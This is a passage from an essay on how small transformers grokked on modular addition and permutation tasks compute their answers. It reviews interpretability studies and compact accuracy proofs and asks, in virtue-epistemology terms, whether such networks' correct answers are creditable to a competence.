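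Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, went beyond the inputs to single neurons and studied the shape formed by the joint activity of all the neurons for each learned representation. Across hundreds of circuits, they found equivalent shapes in networks with constant and with trainable attention, and concluded that both kinds of network use the same algorithm.

Any unified account has to allow for the measured differences between networks. In one of Zhong and colleagues' networks, the right answer's score depended strongly on the distance between the numbers being added, and in the other it depended much less. McCracken and colleagues allow for this by comparing their procedure to a standard method of searching a set of connected points, which programmers can write in several ways without changing the method. Two networks can therefore share the abstract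 procedure and still differ in which sums are most vulnerable to error.

McCracken and colleagues relate the dispute to the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, how it solves it and what physically carries out the solution. They place their procedure at the level of the problem, but it seems to fit better at the level of method, because it rules out some ways of solving the problem. For example, a table that stored all 12,769 answers would solve the same problem without using approximate cosets.

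### Permutations and multiplication

Similar disagreements arise when networks learn other operations. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied networks that learn to combine any two of the 120 permutations of five objects, where the order of the two inputs matters. They proposed that the network turns each input into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and gives the highest score to the permutation whose matrix matches the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, so the Clock algorithm is a special case of this method.

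Mathematicians call a suitable set of matrices a representation. In the main network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only these reduced the loss by 70%. But which representations the networks learned, and in what order, varied between training runs. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks follow common principles without learning the same circuits.

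Stander and others later disputed this account. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander's group examined networks trained in the same way and found circuits based on cosets instead of matrix multiplication. One kind of coset consists of the 24 permutations that move a particular object to a particular place. A network that computes where each object ends up has identified the permutation, much as the remainders modulo 7 and 13 identify a number below 91.

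A good fit between a representation and the logits is consistent with both accounts. One of the main network's two representations captures where each object goes, and the other captures whether the permutation is even or odd, meaning whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. A neuron that responds to a coset of either kind produces a pattern that the corresponding representation, together with a constant, describes exactly. Choosing between the accounts therefore requires evidence about how the neurons combine their inputs.

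Listing the numbers in a different order brought the disagreement about multiplication closer to resolution. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) reported that networks trained on modular multiplication used every frequency, unlike those trained on addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) argued that this finding came from listing the numbers in the wrong order.

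Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and the exponent is called its discrete logarithm. Multiplying two of these numbers modulo 113 means adding their exponents modulo 112. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 243, or 17 modulo 113. Power and colleagues pointed out that multiplication modulo 113 and addition modulo 112 are therefore the same task for a network that receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols.

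Nguyen trained a network of the standard design to multiply modulo 113, leaving out zero, which has no discrete logarithm. With the numbers in order of their discrete logarithms, 496 of the 512 neurons each had more than 85% of their activity at a single frequency, and only four frequencies stood out in the embeddings. No neuron passed 85% with the numbers in their usual order. The same pattern appeared with ten prime moduli and in about 80% of training runs with a modulus of 113. However, Nguyen did no ablations, so the evidence that the network's answers depend on these frequencies is weaker than for addition.

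If Nguyen is right, nothing inside such a network marks it as multiplying instead of adding. We could assign a different number to each symbol and describe the same weights as adding modulo 112. Whether the network's competence is in multiplication depends on what people use the symbols to stand for. The same goes for the addition network, so its competence in *addition* depends partly on how researchers label its inputs and outputs. Its circuit fits the structure of the task, which does not depend on the labels.

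Furuta and colleagues also tested which parts of a trained network could be reused for other operations. They froze the embeddings from one network and trained the rest on a new task, or froze the attention and MLP layers and trained new embeddings and output weights. Embeddings transferred well between addition and subtraction but badly between either and multiplication. By contrast, frozen layers from addition helped with multiplication when training data was scarce. One would expect this if multiplication uses the same procedure on differently arranged numbers. The test is imperfect, however, because frozen layers from subtraction hindered learning even when the new task was also subtraction.

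### How the learning rule selects a solution

Training can also change how many neurons take part in a computation without changing the algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 31, using different learning rules, which determine how errors change the weights.

Under some rules, the networks memorized their training pairs but stayed near zero accuracy on held-out pairs for 15,000 epochs. Under every rule that produced grokking, the researchers found the same wave-based algorithm, not the Pizza algorithm. In the first hidden layer, however, the standard rule concentrated the computation in the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons. When the researchers modified the rule so that every neuron got an equally strong training signal, the figure rose to 254.

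| Measure | Standard rule | Equal training signals |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Neurons removed, most damaging first, before accuracy fell below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Epochs needed to learn subtraction afterwards | 640 | 1,540 |
| Epochs needed to learn multiplication afterwards | 1,800 | 1,940 |

An untrained network needed about 1,410 epochs to learn subtraction and 1,200 to learn multiplication. Learning addition first therefore sped up subtraction only if the computation was concentrated. Much of that speedup came from neurons that addition had left nearly unused and so were free for the new task. Learning addition first slowed multiplication whether or not the computation was concentrated, which fits with the finding that multiplication needs a different arrangement of the numbers.

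These results are evidence against defining the competence by the neurons that carry it out. Sager and colleagues could switch a trained network to the modified rule and spread its computation across the layer while its accuracy on held-out pairs stayed above 98%. It is more natural to say that the network kept the same competence while its implementation changed and became more resistant to damage than to say that it gradually lost one competence and gained another, since it gave nearly all the same answers by the same algorithm.

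### One finite table

The networks discussed so far learned many operations and moduli, but each network usually learned only one operation with one modulus. Their variety shows that the training method works widely, but doesn't show how far any one network's competence extends. The main addition network, for example, completes a single finite table.

Within that table, the network's ability to handle new pairs depends on each number having appeared in training, because the network learns each number's positions on the circles from the training pairs. Each number is the first operand in about 34 of those pairs. Chughtai and colleagues describe their networks' embeddings as memorized look-up tables, and the description also fits the addition network. The procedure for combining positions is general, but the network has to learn the positions separately for each number.

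Suppose researchers left every pair containing 55 out of the training data. Standard experiments hold out pairs, not whole numbers, but the result is fairly predictable from how the network learns. No training example would push the embedding of 55 towards its proper positions. With the usual settings, weight decay would multiply the embedding by 0.999 at every step, leaving it at about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 steps. It would then sit almost exactly at the centre of every circle and carry practically no information.

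The network could still give 55 as an answer, because training on sums such as 20 + 35 would have set the weights that score it, but it could not add 55 to anything. A person who can add can also add a number they haven't seen before, because written numerals are built from digits and the same rules apply to reading new ones. The network's symbols have no parts, so nothing about a new symbol indicates where it belongs among the numbers.

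The network receives no information about the modulus, which is built into the spacing of the numbers on its circles, so it keeps adding modulo 113 even when the task uses a new modulus. It will answer 55 + 71 with 13 even if a researcher wants the sum modulo 97, which is 29. For sums below 97, its answers come from its competence in adding modulo 113 and are correct modulo 97 only because the two operations agree there.

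### Adding more than two numbers

The standard network accepts exactly two numbers and an equals sign. It could add three numbers only if someone fed its answer for the first two back in with the third. This should work, because every answer is also one of the 113 possible inputs, but whoever arranges the steps would be doing part of the task.

In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained simple networks to add more numbers at once, with a separate network for each count k. These networks also learned waves. The researchers proved that 2²ᵏ⁻² × (P − 1) neurons are enough for the best solution of this kind, though they noted that fewer might be enough. For a modulus of 47, the formula gives 184 neurons for two numbers and 2,944 for four. The delay in generalization became less pronounced as k increased.

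A single network that can add lists of any length is harder to obtain. In *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, Huang and Li (2025) studied two-layer networks whose only input is a count of how often each number occurs. They proved that such a network, if it has the usual kind of neuron and no constant terms, cannot get every sum right at two different lengths unless the lengths differ by a multiple of the modulus.

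For example, the tally for 1 + 1 + 1 is the tally for 1 + 1 multiplied by 1.5, and in such a network this multiplies every score by 1.5 as well. The same answer therefore still scores highest, although the right answer has changed from 2 to 3.

Networks whose neurons compute a sine do not have this limitation. With constant terms, two sine neurons are enough for sums of any length, because a sine repeats with every full turn, however large the total. Huang and Li trained both kinds of network on sums of between 2 and 19 numbers and tested them on sums of up to 811. With enough training data, the sine networks stayed almost perfect on sums far longer than those in training, while the usual kind did poorly even on familiar lengths and fell to chance on longer ones. This wider competence depended on a design that already contained the periodic pattern. The result shows that learning to add two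 numbers on a circle does not by itself enable a network to add many, though it does not apply directly to the 2023 transformer, which has attention and treats its inputs differently.

### The level at which to describe the competence

The test proposed earlier was to find the widest task on which a single basis explains the network's success. For the main network, that task is adding any two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, given as the symbols it was trained on. "Modular addition" without a fixed modulus is too broad, because the basis gives wrong answers for other moduli. The same circuit also handles pairs from the training set, so "adding the held-out pairs" is too narrow.

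A description of the network's competence has to include its method as well as its task. A network that had stored the whole addition table would succeed on exactly the same inputs, but its competence would be recall. The grokked network gives each number learned positions and combines them by a common procedure. McCracken and colleagues describe their approximate theorem at roughly this level of detail, which is also the level at which Chughtai and colleagues found regularities between training runs.

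Finer descriptions have other uses. An engineer who wants to predict which sums will fail first if part of the network is damaged needs to know whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, and how many neurons share the computation. But if we included those details in the competence, two networks that add equally well and for broadly the same reason would have different competences, and so might a single network before and after Sager and colleagues redistributed its computation. It is better to treat the details as facts about the seat of the competence. The first step of the argument can then leave the details of the method open, but "adding modulo P" in that step must refer to the particular modulus the network trained on.

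## How complete the explanation is and whether credit needs it

The case for the network's competence relies on Nanda and colleagues' explanation of how it adds, which they described as complete. In one version of their abstract, they wrote that they "fully reverse engineer the algorithm learned by these networks". In another, they claimed that it is possible to "fully reverse engineer trained networks". The second claim is stronger, because someone can know which procedure a network follows without knowing how each of its parts carries it out.

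### What the first account left open

The 2023 account covers the circles in the embeddings, the waves in a + b in the neurons' outputs, and the weights that turn those waves into scores. It explains much less of what happens inside the neurons. The angle-addition identities need products such as cos wa · cos wb. Two attention heads supply some of these products, but the neurons have to produce the rest, and a neuron only adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. Nanda and colleagues found that formulas containing the right products fit most of the neurons well. But they got the formulas by running the network on every pair and fitting curves to the results, which shows that the products are there but not how the neurons make them.

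In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues identified this as the last unexplained part of the standard account. One of them, Lawrence Chan, had also worked on the 2023 paper. They made the same criticism of Zhong and colleagues, who had checked what a Pizza network's neurons do by listing their outputs for every possible input. Such a list is accurate, but it explains no more than the layer itself does.

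The explanation had smaller gaps too. Nanda and colleagues ignored a connection that carries information around the MLP layer because cutting it didn't change accuracy, though doing so raised the very small loss nearly fourfold. They also had no theory to predict when held-out accuracy would jump. In a later self-review attached to the post *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda said he was proud of the research but that people often overrate it.

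### How neurons that cannot multiply produce products

Yip and colleagues studied Pizza networks with constant attention, a modulus of 59 and 512 neurons. In these networks, the neurons have to double the angle of the midpoint between the two numbers without help from attention.

They found that a neuron gives the most support to answers at twice the angle it responds to most strongly. On a clock face, a neuron that responds most when the midpoint lies towards 2 supports the answer 4, and one that responds most at 3 supports 6. Suppose there are twelve such neurons, one for each hour, and the sum is 1 + 3. The midpoint lies towards 2. Ignoring the midpoint's distance from the centre, the neuron at 2 responds with a strength of 1, the neurons at 1 and 3 with 0.87, and the neurons at 0 and 4 with 0.5. The other seven output zero. Each active neuron adds to the scores a wave that peaks at the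 answer it supports. The neurons on either side of 2 form pairs whose waves are equally strong and peak at equal distances on either side of 4, so the total is a single wave that peaks at 4.

The doubled angle comes from the cut-off at zero, without any neuron multiplying one number by another. A wave with its negative half removed equals a sum of several waves, one of which has twice the original frequency. When the network combines neurons from all around the circle, that wave remains and the others largely cancel.

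With more neurons, the total approaches an integral, the exact area under a curve. Each neuron acts like one of the thin rectangles that students use to estimate such an area. If φ stands for a neuron's phase (the offset that fixes the angle at which it responds most) and ReLU for the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, the integral over a full turn of φ is

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a + b − c).

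The right-hand side is two thirds of the Clock algorithm's score for the candidate c. Multiplying it by the midpoint's distance from the centre, as these networks do, gives the Pizza score. Even the twelve neurons on the clock face come close to the exact value of 0.67 for the right answer. Their total, multiplied by the gap between neurons, is 0.72 for 1 + 3 and 0.64 for 1 + 4, whose midpoint falls between two hours.

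The network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely had many more neurons on each circle. At k = 12, they were unevenly spaced, with an average gap of about 3 degrees. The table shows how far the network's sums were from the exact integral at its four key frequencies, as a share of the integral's average size.

| | k = 12 | k = 18 | k = 21 | k = 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, from checking every case | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
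| Largest error that the proof allows | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

Yip and colleagues derived the second row from the fact that the curve's slope never exceeds 2, which limits how far each rectangle can miss the true area. They added up these limits and allowed for phases that were not exactly doubled. The resulting limit holds for every a, b and c, and calculating it takes a number of steps proportional to the number of neurons. A limit of 100% would be useless, since estimating the integral as zero also gives an error of 100%.

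The proven limits are about ten to twenty times larger than the actual errors because the proof assumes that all the errors add up. In the network, crowded rectangles partly offset sparse ones next to them, but Yip and colleagues had no quick way to calculate how much. The limits also leave out some smaller contributions to the scores, such as the neurons' constant terms, so they apply to the main part of what the neurons compute and don't guarantee the accuracy of the whole network.

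The analysis also explained why the Clock formula accounted for 98% of the variance in this network's logits and the Pizza formula for only 86%, even though the neurons seemed to be running the Pizza algorithm. Most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, which adds to the right answer's score for pairs that lie nearly opposite each other on the main circle, where the Pizza algorithm is weakest. This weak response would also explain the fainter circles that Zhong and colleagues had noticed in their own network.

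Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, as the account requires. Those 100 networks had 358 key frequencies between them, and the errors were below 10% for 295. The account therefore fits most networks of this kind but not all.

It shows that ordinary neurons can supply the products without multiplying. It does not strictly complete the explanation of the 2023 network, where attention does part of the multiplying. But Swaroop and He et al. also found the same relation between input and output phases in networks of other designs, so the 2023 network's neurons may well work in a similar way.

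### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Yip and colleagues judged their explanation by a standard from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). That paper uses an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The proof consists of a program that calculates the bound from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that the bound never exceeds the true accuracy.

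One way to prove a minimum accuracy for the network is to run it on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy and needs no explanation, but it is the longest proof. At the other extreme, a guarantee of at least 0% accuracy requires no work. A good explanation gives a high guarantee from a short calculation, because the calculation can cover many inputs at once.

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on networks that find the largest number in a sequence of four, each between 0 and 63. This task is simpler than modular addition and has nearly 17 million possible sequences. The networks had a single attention head and no MLP layer. The head gave larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copied the number that received the most. The table gives average results for 151 networks.

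| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the network's division into three separate paths | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how attention depends on size | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The second method works because Gross and colleagues showed that checking sequences with at most three different numbers is enough. If the network is right on all the simpler sequences that correspond to a longer one, it must also be right on the longer one. The third method also treats all sufficiently small numbers as a group and assumes the worst case for them.

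These proofs differ from ordinary ablation because they have to allow for the most harmful values that the unexplained parts of a network could take. Gross and colleagues call these unexplained parts "noise", and dealing with them was the main obstacle. When they simplified several tables of weights separately, the error in each was small, but the worst possible combination of those errors was far larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

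Their results support the link between guarantees and explanations. The guarantee tended to be higher for networks that the explanation of attention fitted more closely, even when the proofs were the same length. But the guarantee also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Without one algebraic trick, the 70.2% in the table would have been 34.9% for about the same amount of calculation.

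### Guarantees for permutation networks

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a task closer to modular addition. They trained 100 networks to combine permutations of five objects, the task on which Chughtai's and Stander's groups had disagreed.

In this explanation, the neurons form sets. Each set corresponds to a small collection of vectors that the permutations only rearrange, and has a neuron for every pair of vectors. If a set is complete, a candidate's score depends only on how the candidate differs from the right answer. A network that matched this description exactly would treat all 14,400 pairs of permutations alike, so a single run would be enough to check it. The program builds this idealized network and calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealized scores.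 For example, if the right answer leads by 5 in the idealized network and the differences could reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must get the answer right.

This took about a third of the time needed to check every pair. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks and guaranteed nothing for roughly half, although all the networks were almost perfectly accurate. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of those networks did not match the explanation. Some, for instance, lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors. The failed proofs exposed gaps that the researchers might otherwise have missed. An earlier explanation, based on cosets, gave an accuracy guarantee of 0% for every network.

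A guarantee of 0% does not refute an explanation, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because the explanation may be partly right or the proof's bound may be looser than necessary. Stander and colleagues had used interventions to support the coset explanation. When Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network that could not have been working that way, the results again favored the coset explanation. Ablations and other interventions can therefore produce the results an explanation predicts even when the explanation is wrong.

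This affects step 2 of the argument, which relies on ablations. The evidence for the 2023 network is stronger than an isolated intervention would provide, because the ablations matched what researchers had already found in the weights. Still, neither Nanda and colleagues nor Yip and colleagues derived a guarantee of a whole network's accuracy from their account.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four ways of explaining networks or testing such explanations, and rate compact proofs highly because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. (Jaburi also worked on the permutation study.) On their view, a good explanation compresses what it explains, and compression comes in degrees. So it is fair to call the procedure the 2023 network follows "fully reverse-engineered", but the phrase is an exaggeration if it means researchers can account for everything the weights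 do.

### Competence without an explanation

These gaps do not make the network's answers less creditable. Sosa's definition requires a competence to have a basis in the performer, but it doesn't require anyone to have described that basis. If it did, few human skills would count as competences. Most cyclists can't say how they keep their balance, and people rightly credited archers with their hits long before anyone knew how nerves control muscles.

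Power and colleagues trained networks on modular addition before anyone had published the Clock algorithm. If those networks added on circles, as the arrangement of their output weights suggests, their correct answers already came from a competence. The 2023 analysis gave researchers better grounds for saying so, but it did not change how the networks had produced their earlier answers.

A success is creditable because the competence produced it, and an explanation of the mechanism helps to show that it did. Steps 1 to 4 of the argument could be true of a network that nobody had examined, and step 5 is about how well researchers can check them.

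Greco holds that an ability must be a salient part of the explanation of the success, but this doesn't require anyone to have explained the ability. His account may seem to blur this distinction because, if salience depends on what people know and care about, a discovery about the mechanism could change who deserves credit. But we can explain a success by an ability without knowing the mechanism. "She hit the target because she is a good archer" can be true and informative when nobody knows what goes on in her brain.

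Gaps in an explanation still weaken the evidence, some more than others. Before 2024, researchers did not know how the neurons carried out multiplication, but ablations had shown that the answers depended on the resulting waves, so another source of the answers was unlikely. A gap would be more serious if the unexplained part of the network might contain stored answers. In a network this small, researchers can settle that question by removing the unexplained part and checking all 12,769 input pairs. Worst-case proofs are necessary only when there are too many inputs to try.

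The comparison in step 5 is less secure. Researchers have derived guarantees of high accuracy from their explanations of the networks that find the largest of four numbers and of some permutation networks. By that measure, these networks are arguably better understood than the addition networks. But guarantees for different tasks are hard to compare, and the addition networks have a longer record of independent study. It would be safer to say that grokked modular addition is among the clearest cases of success through competence than that it is the clearest.

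### Whether a known mechanism leaves anything to credit

A complete explanation might seem to threaten credit in a different way. Before the analysis, the network appeared to have an ability because it could answer unfamiliar sums. Now we can trace an answer through waves, cut-offs and weighted sums. If these fully explain the answer, there may seem to be nothing left for a competence to explain.

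On Sosa's account, the mechanism is the basis of the competence, whereas this worry treats the competence as an extra cause that would have to act alongside the mechanism or not at all. A chemist who explains why a glass shattered by describing the bonds between its atoms is explaining what its fragility consists in, and the glass was still fragile. Similarly, the circuit gives the network its disposition to add correctly, so the competence is at work when the circuit produces the right answer.

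The worry also has implausible consequences. If a known mechanism cancelled credit, archers would lose credit for their shots once physiologists fully explained how people aim. Credit would then depend on our ignorance, so two equally skilled archers could deserve different amounts of it because scientists had studied only one of them.

Discovering a mechanism can take credit away when it shows that the success had a different source. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to slight, unintended movements by his questioners. Hans was skilled at reading people, but his right answers did not come from an ability to add. Nanda and colleagues found that their network uses a procedure that gives the right answer because turning through one angle and then another is a way of adding. If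 they had found that it relied on stored answers to related pairs, for example, their discovery would have been similar to Pfungst's.

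## Whether the credit belongs to the network

Clever Hans earned no credit for arithmetic because his right answers didn't come from doing arithmetic. The network's answers do come from a method of adding, but so do the answers of machines that few people would credit with anything. This is a difficulty for step 4 of the argument, which holds that such success is creditable to the performer's competence.

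### The pocket calculator

A pocket calculator with a key for addition modulo 113 would meet the conditions in steps 1 to 3 at least as well as the network does. Its wiring would be a stable basis for adding, its answers would come from that wiring, and neither memory nor chance would explain them. If the calculator earns no credit for answering 55 + 71 with 13, then either step 4 is false or the network has something that the calculator lacks.

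According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the virtue epistemologist Linda Zagzebski points out that a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable coffee machine. She argues that a true belief is likewise no better for having come from a reliable method, so the extra value of knowledge must come from the knower's virtuous agency. But her argument concerns value, and a success can be due to a competence without being any more valuable for it. A calculator stuck at 13 gives the right answer to 55 + 71 modulo 113 by luck, whereas a working calculator gives it because of how it is wired.

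The network differs from the calculator mainly in its history. Engineers built the calculator's method into it, while the network learned its method from examples, replacing stored answers with a rule. This history doesn't matter under Sosa's definition of competence, which requires a basis in the performer but sets no condition on how the basis got there. That seems right. Suppose someone copies the trained weights onto a second computer. The copy has never learned anything, yet it adds 55 and 71 with the same circuit, and it would be odd to credit the original's answer to competence but not the copy's. The networks that Swaroop built by formula, without training, could also add.

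Zagzebski's account gives learning a larger role. In *Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Responsibility*, Brogaard quotes her definition of a virtue as "a deep and enduring acquired excellence of a person", so an innate ability would not be a virtue. The definition also requires a characteristic motivation to bring about some end and reliable success in bringing it about. This emphasis on learning doesn't help the case for crediting the network, because the network isn't a person and has no obvious motive.

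The simplest response is to accept that the calculator's answers are creditable to its competence too. This doesn't affect step 5, which compares neural networks with one another, but it shows how modest this kind of credit is. It may even be too modest to amount to success. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio describe an atom of uranium-238. When the atom decays, its disposition to decay is fully responsible, because nothing outside the atom has to contribute. Yet nobody would say that the atom had succeeded at anything, so the network needs an aim as well as a disposition to count as succeeding.

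### Aims without intentions

Sosa's account covers heartbeats, so an aim need not be an intention. A function can also supply an aim. Philosophers distinguish two sources of functions. A thing has a design function if someone made it for a purpose, as with the calculator. It has an etiological function if one of its effects explains why it exists or persists. Hearts exist because pumping blood kept earlier animals alive. They also make a thumping sound, but that isn't their function, because it doesn't explain why animals have them.

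The addition network has a design function, since researchers set it up to add. It may also have an etiological function. Beckmann and Queloz report an argument by Mollo and Millière that language models acquire functions because training selects internal states for their effects. Such functions provide a standard of correctness, so it is an error if a state whose function is to represent one thing becomes active in response to another. The same reasoning would apply to the addition circuit, which grew during training because it helped produce the right answers.

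Evolution, however, selects among many organisms, while training adjusts a single network in small steps. The two are most alike within each neuron, where frequencies compete and one usually comes to dominate. It is harder to say which of the circuit's effects training selected. The loss measured only how well the network's scores fitted the labels on its training pairs, so perhaps the circuit's function is to reproduce labels rather than to add.

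When Doshi and colleagues' networks gave the true sum for a pair with a false training label, the answer was a success if the network's function was to add and a failure if it was to reproduce labels. The circuit persisted because of its effect on pairs with true labels. For those pairs the label and the sum were the same, so the selection history fits both functions. But an explanation of how the circuit produced that effect has to mention sums, because the circuit works by adding angles. This favours addition as the function, although someone who thinks that only selection history matters could disagree.

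Ólafsson (2025), in *Trust, Testimony, and Transmission*, applies Sosa's framework to AI and considers the related problem that large language models might not seem to aim at truth, because their design function is to produce plausible text. Ólafsson replies that perception and memory reliably deliver accurate information even though they evolved to help organisms survive. Whether a system has the reliable connection with truth that competence requires depends on how well it performs in suitable conditions. This reply is less necessary for the addition network, because its makers wanted correct sums.

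### Whether the makers deserve the credit

Even if the network has an aim, the credit for achieving it may belong to the researchers or to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. The researchers chose the task, the design and the weight decay, and the optimizer found the circuit. Nanda and colleagues' networks generalized only under weight decay or a comparable pressure, so the researchers' choice was decisive.

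Jennifer Lackey's objections to the view that knowledge requires credit have a similar structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two of her cases. In one, Morris arrives in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The passer-by knows the city extremely well and gives him correct directions, which Morris immediately believes. Lackey argues that Morris gains knowledge but deserves no credit for it, because the passer-by's contribution is the most salient part of the explanation of why he is right. Her other case is innate knowledge. If such knowledge is possible, the most salient part of the explanation would be natural selection or some other evolutionary mechanism.

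When the network gives a memorized answer to a training pair, it is in a position like Morris's, because the researchers supplied that answer. Nobody supplies the answer to a held-out pair. The circuit is more like innate knowledge, since the optimizer put it in place before the network received the question, but innate knowledge is a ready-made belief and the circuit is an ability. Natural selection produced human eyesight, and we still credit a birdwatcher with recognizing a heron. If the process that produced an ability deserved all the credit for its later use, nobody would deserve any for seeing or remembering.

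The replies to Lackey help show how a network could share credit with its makers. Sosa gives Morris partial credit, holding that the success is due mainly to a competence spread across the people who passed on the information, but that Morris's own part is enough to make his belief apt. Greco argues that several people can earn credit for a cooperative success if their efforts and abilities are "appropriately involved", even if some contribute less than others. The circuit is certainly involved when the network adds a held-out pair. Greco's later account of testimony fits the network less well, because it treats passing on knowledge as a joint action, and the network doesn't intend to cooperate with anyone.

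Riggs doubts that Morris has gained knowledge. If someone asked Morris the way soon afterwards, it would be improper for him simply to assert that the tower is two blocks away. Riggs also relies on his distinction between praise and attributability, which a defender of step 4 can also use.

Lackey responded that a notion of credit demanding enough to exclude Gettier cases also excludes much of what we learn from other people, while a weaker notion lets the Gettier cases back in. The network's answers to held-out problems largely avoid this dilemma. Requiring an answer to manifest the network's competence excludes the lucky answers from early in training but includes the later ones, since nobody gave the network those answers, so the requirement does not need to be weakened to include them.

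Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio question whether other people's contributions reduce a person's credit. In their example, Aino has promised to meet a friend at Shibuya station in Tokyo at noon. She can't work out the route from the metro maps, so she asks more than ten local people for help in the course of 90 minutes, and she arrives on time. They think she deserves as much credit for keeping her promise as if she had walked there with a map. If they are right, the network's share of the credit needn't be small just because the researchers contributed a lot. But Aino's credit may depend on her decisions to leave early and ask for help, and the network made no such decisions.

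Researchers can take credit for producing a network that adds, as a coach can for producing a good archer. But hitting the target is still the archer's success, and the answer to 55 + 71 likewise comes from the network's circuit. Weight decay helped to create that circuit but does nothing when the network answers, and the researchers did not choose the circle method.

### Luck in acquiring a competence

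Training involves a good deal of luck, in the random starting weights and the random choice of training pairs, so a network may be lucky to have learned to add. That doesn't make its correct answers lucky, just as a singer who was lucky to be born with perfect pitch doesn't rely on luck to name a note correctly.

Sosa's recent work complicates this by ranking successes according to how securely the performer holds the competence. At the highest level, the performer could not too easily have lost the competence while still being disposed to make the attempt. In an example that Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio take from Sosa, a pilot, Simone, doesn't know that her trainers routinely test her in a simulator. When she judges on a real flight that there is a lake below, she may know this, but not securely, because she could easily have made the same judgement in the simulator.

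The network's competence is secure from one question to the next because the trained weights are fixed. But it is insecure in another respect, because the network produces an answer whether or not it has learned to add. If a different random start had left it unable to add, it would still have answered 55 + 71, probably wrongly.

Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio argue that this kind of insecurity doesn't reduce credit. They imagine Halti, who throws a lifebuoy to a drowning child. The moist air by the river makes her depth perception fail about half the time, and she can't tell when. This time it works, and she saves the child. They think she deserves as much credit as someone with dependable eyesight. On their view, a lucky start would not make the network's later answers less creditable. Sosa's view would deny those answers the highest grade, though they could still be apt. Luck reduces credit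 more when it comes between the competence and the success, as with the two gusts of wind.

### Success without belief

Most philosophers hold that knowledge requires belief, and it is unclear whether the network believes anything. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts several philosophical definitions of knowledge to large language models. On the paper's simplest definition of belief, a model believes a statement if it has high confidence in that statement compared with the alternatives. The main addition network would easily qualify, because its average loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a probability of about 0.9999998 for the right answer.

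Their stricter definition also requires the model to believe everything that follows from the statement and nothing that conflicts with it. It draws on the philosopher Crispin Sartwell's view that a belief has to be part of a system of beliefs. If 55 + 71 is 13 modulo 113, then 13 − 71 is 55, but an addition network can't represent subtraction. No human believes everything that follows from their beliefs either, but a person who can't connect a sum with any other statement hardly has an opinion about it.

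Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreed with a definition of knowledge based on intellectual virtue. They disagreed more about whether language models know anything.

| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
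|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do large language models know things now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they know things, in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things, but that question covered animals as well as machines. The survey asked about language models as they were in 2024, and opinions may have changed since. It provides no direct evidence about small addition networks, but it shows that a philosopher can accept a virtue theory of knowledge and doubt that a machine meets its conditions.

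The virtue definition gives one reason to doubt that the credit belongs to the network. Fierro and colleagues' version requires that only truthfulness motivate the model's belief, and it is hard to say what would count as a motive in the addition network. If training pressures count, truthfulness was not the only motive, because weight decay favoured the circuit for its small weights.

A success can still be creditable despite all this. Brogaard describes a driver who takes the right exit on her way home from work without being conscious of it. She is following a habit and forms no belief about what she is doing, so in Brogaard's view she doesn't know that she is taking the exit. But she drives expertly, and her skill explains why she doesn't end up on the wrong road. The network's answers could similarly come from competence without being knowledge.

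Ólafsson similarly concludes that AI systems in general can be competent, whether or not they have beliefs, if their makers have configured them to predict accurately. To explain what such competence lacks, he borrows Sosa's example of an eye test. The patient starts to guess as the letters get smaller, and the guesses turn out to be reliably right. They are apt but are not judgements, because the patient isn't also competently judging whether they are apt. Ólafsson thinks that narrow AI systems are limited in the same way, and that general AI would need the competence to judge whether its own answers are apt. Greater accuracy at modular addition would not supply that competence.

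### Whether the circuit understands addition

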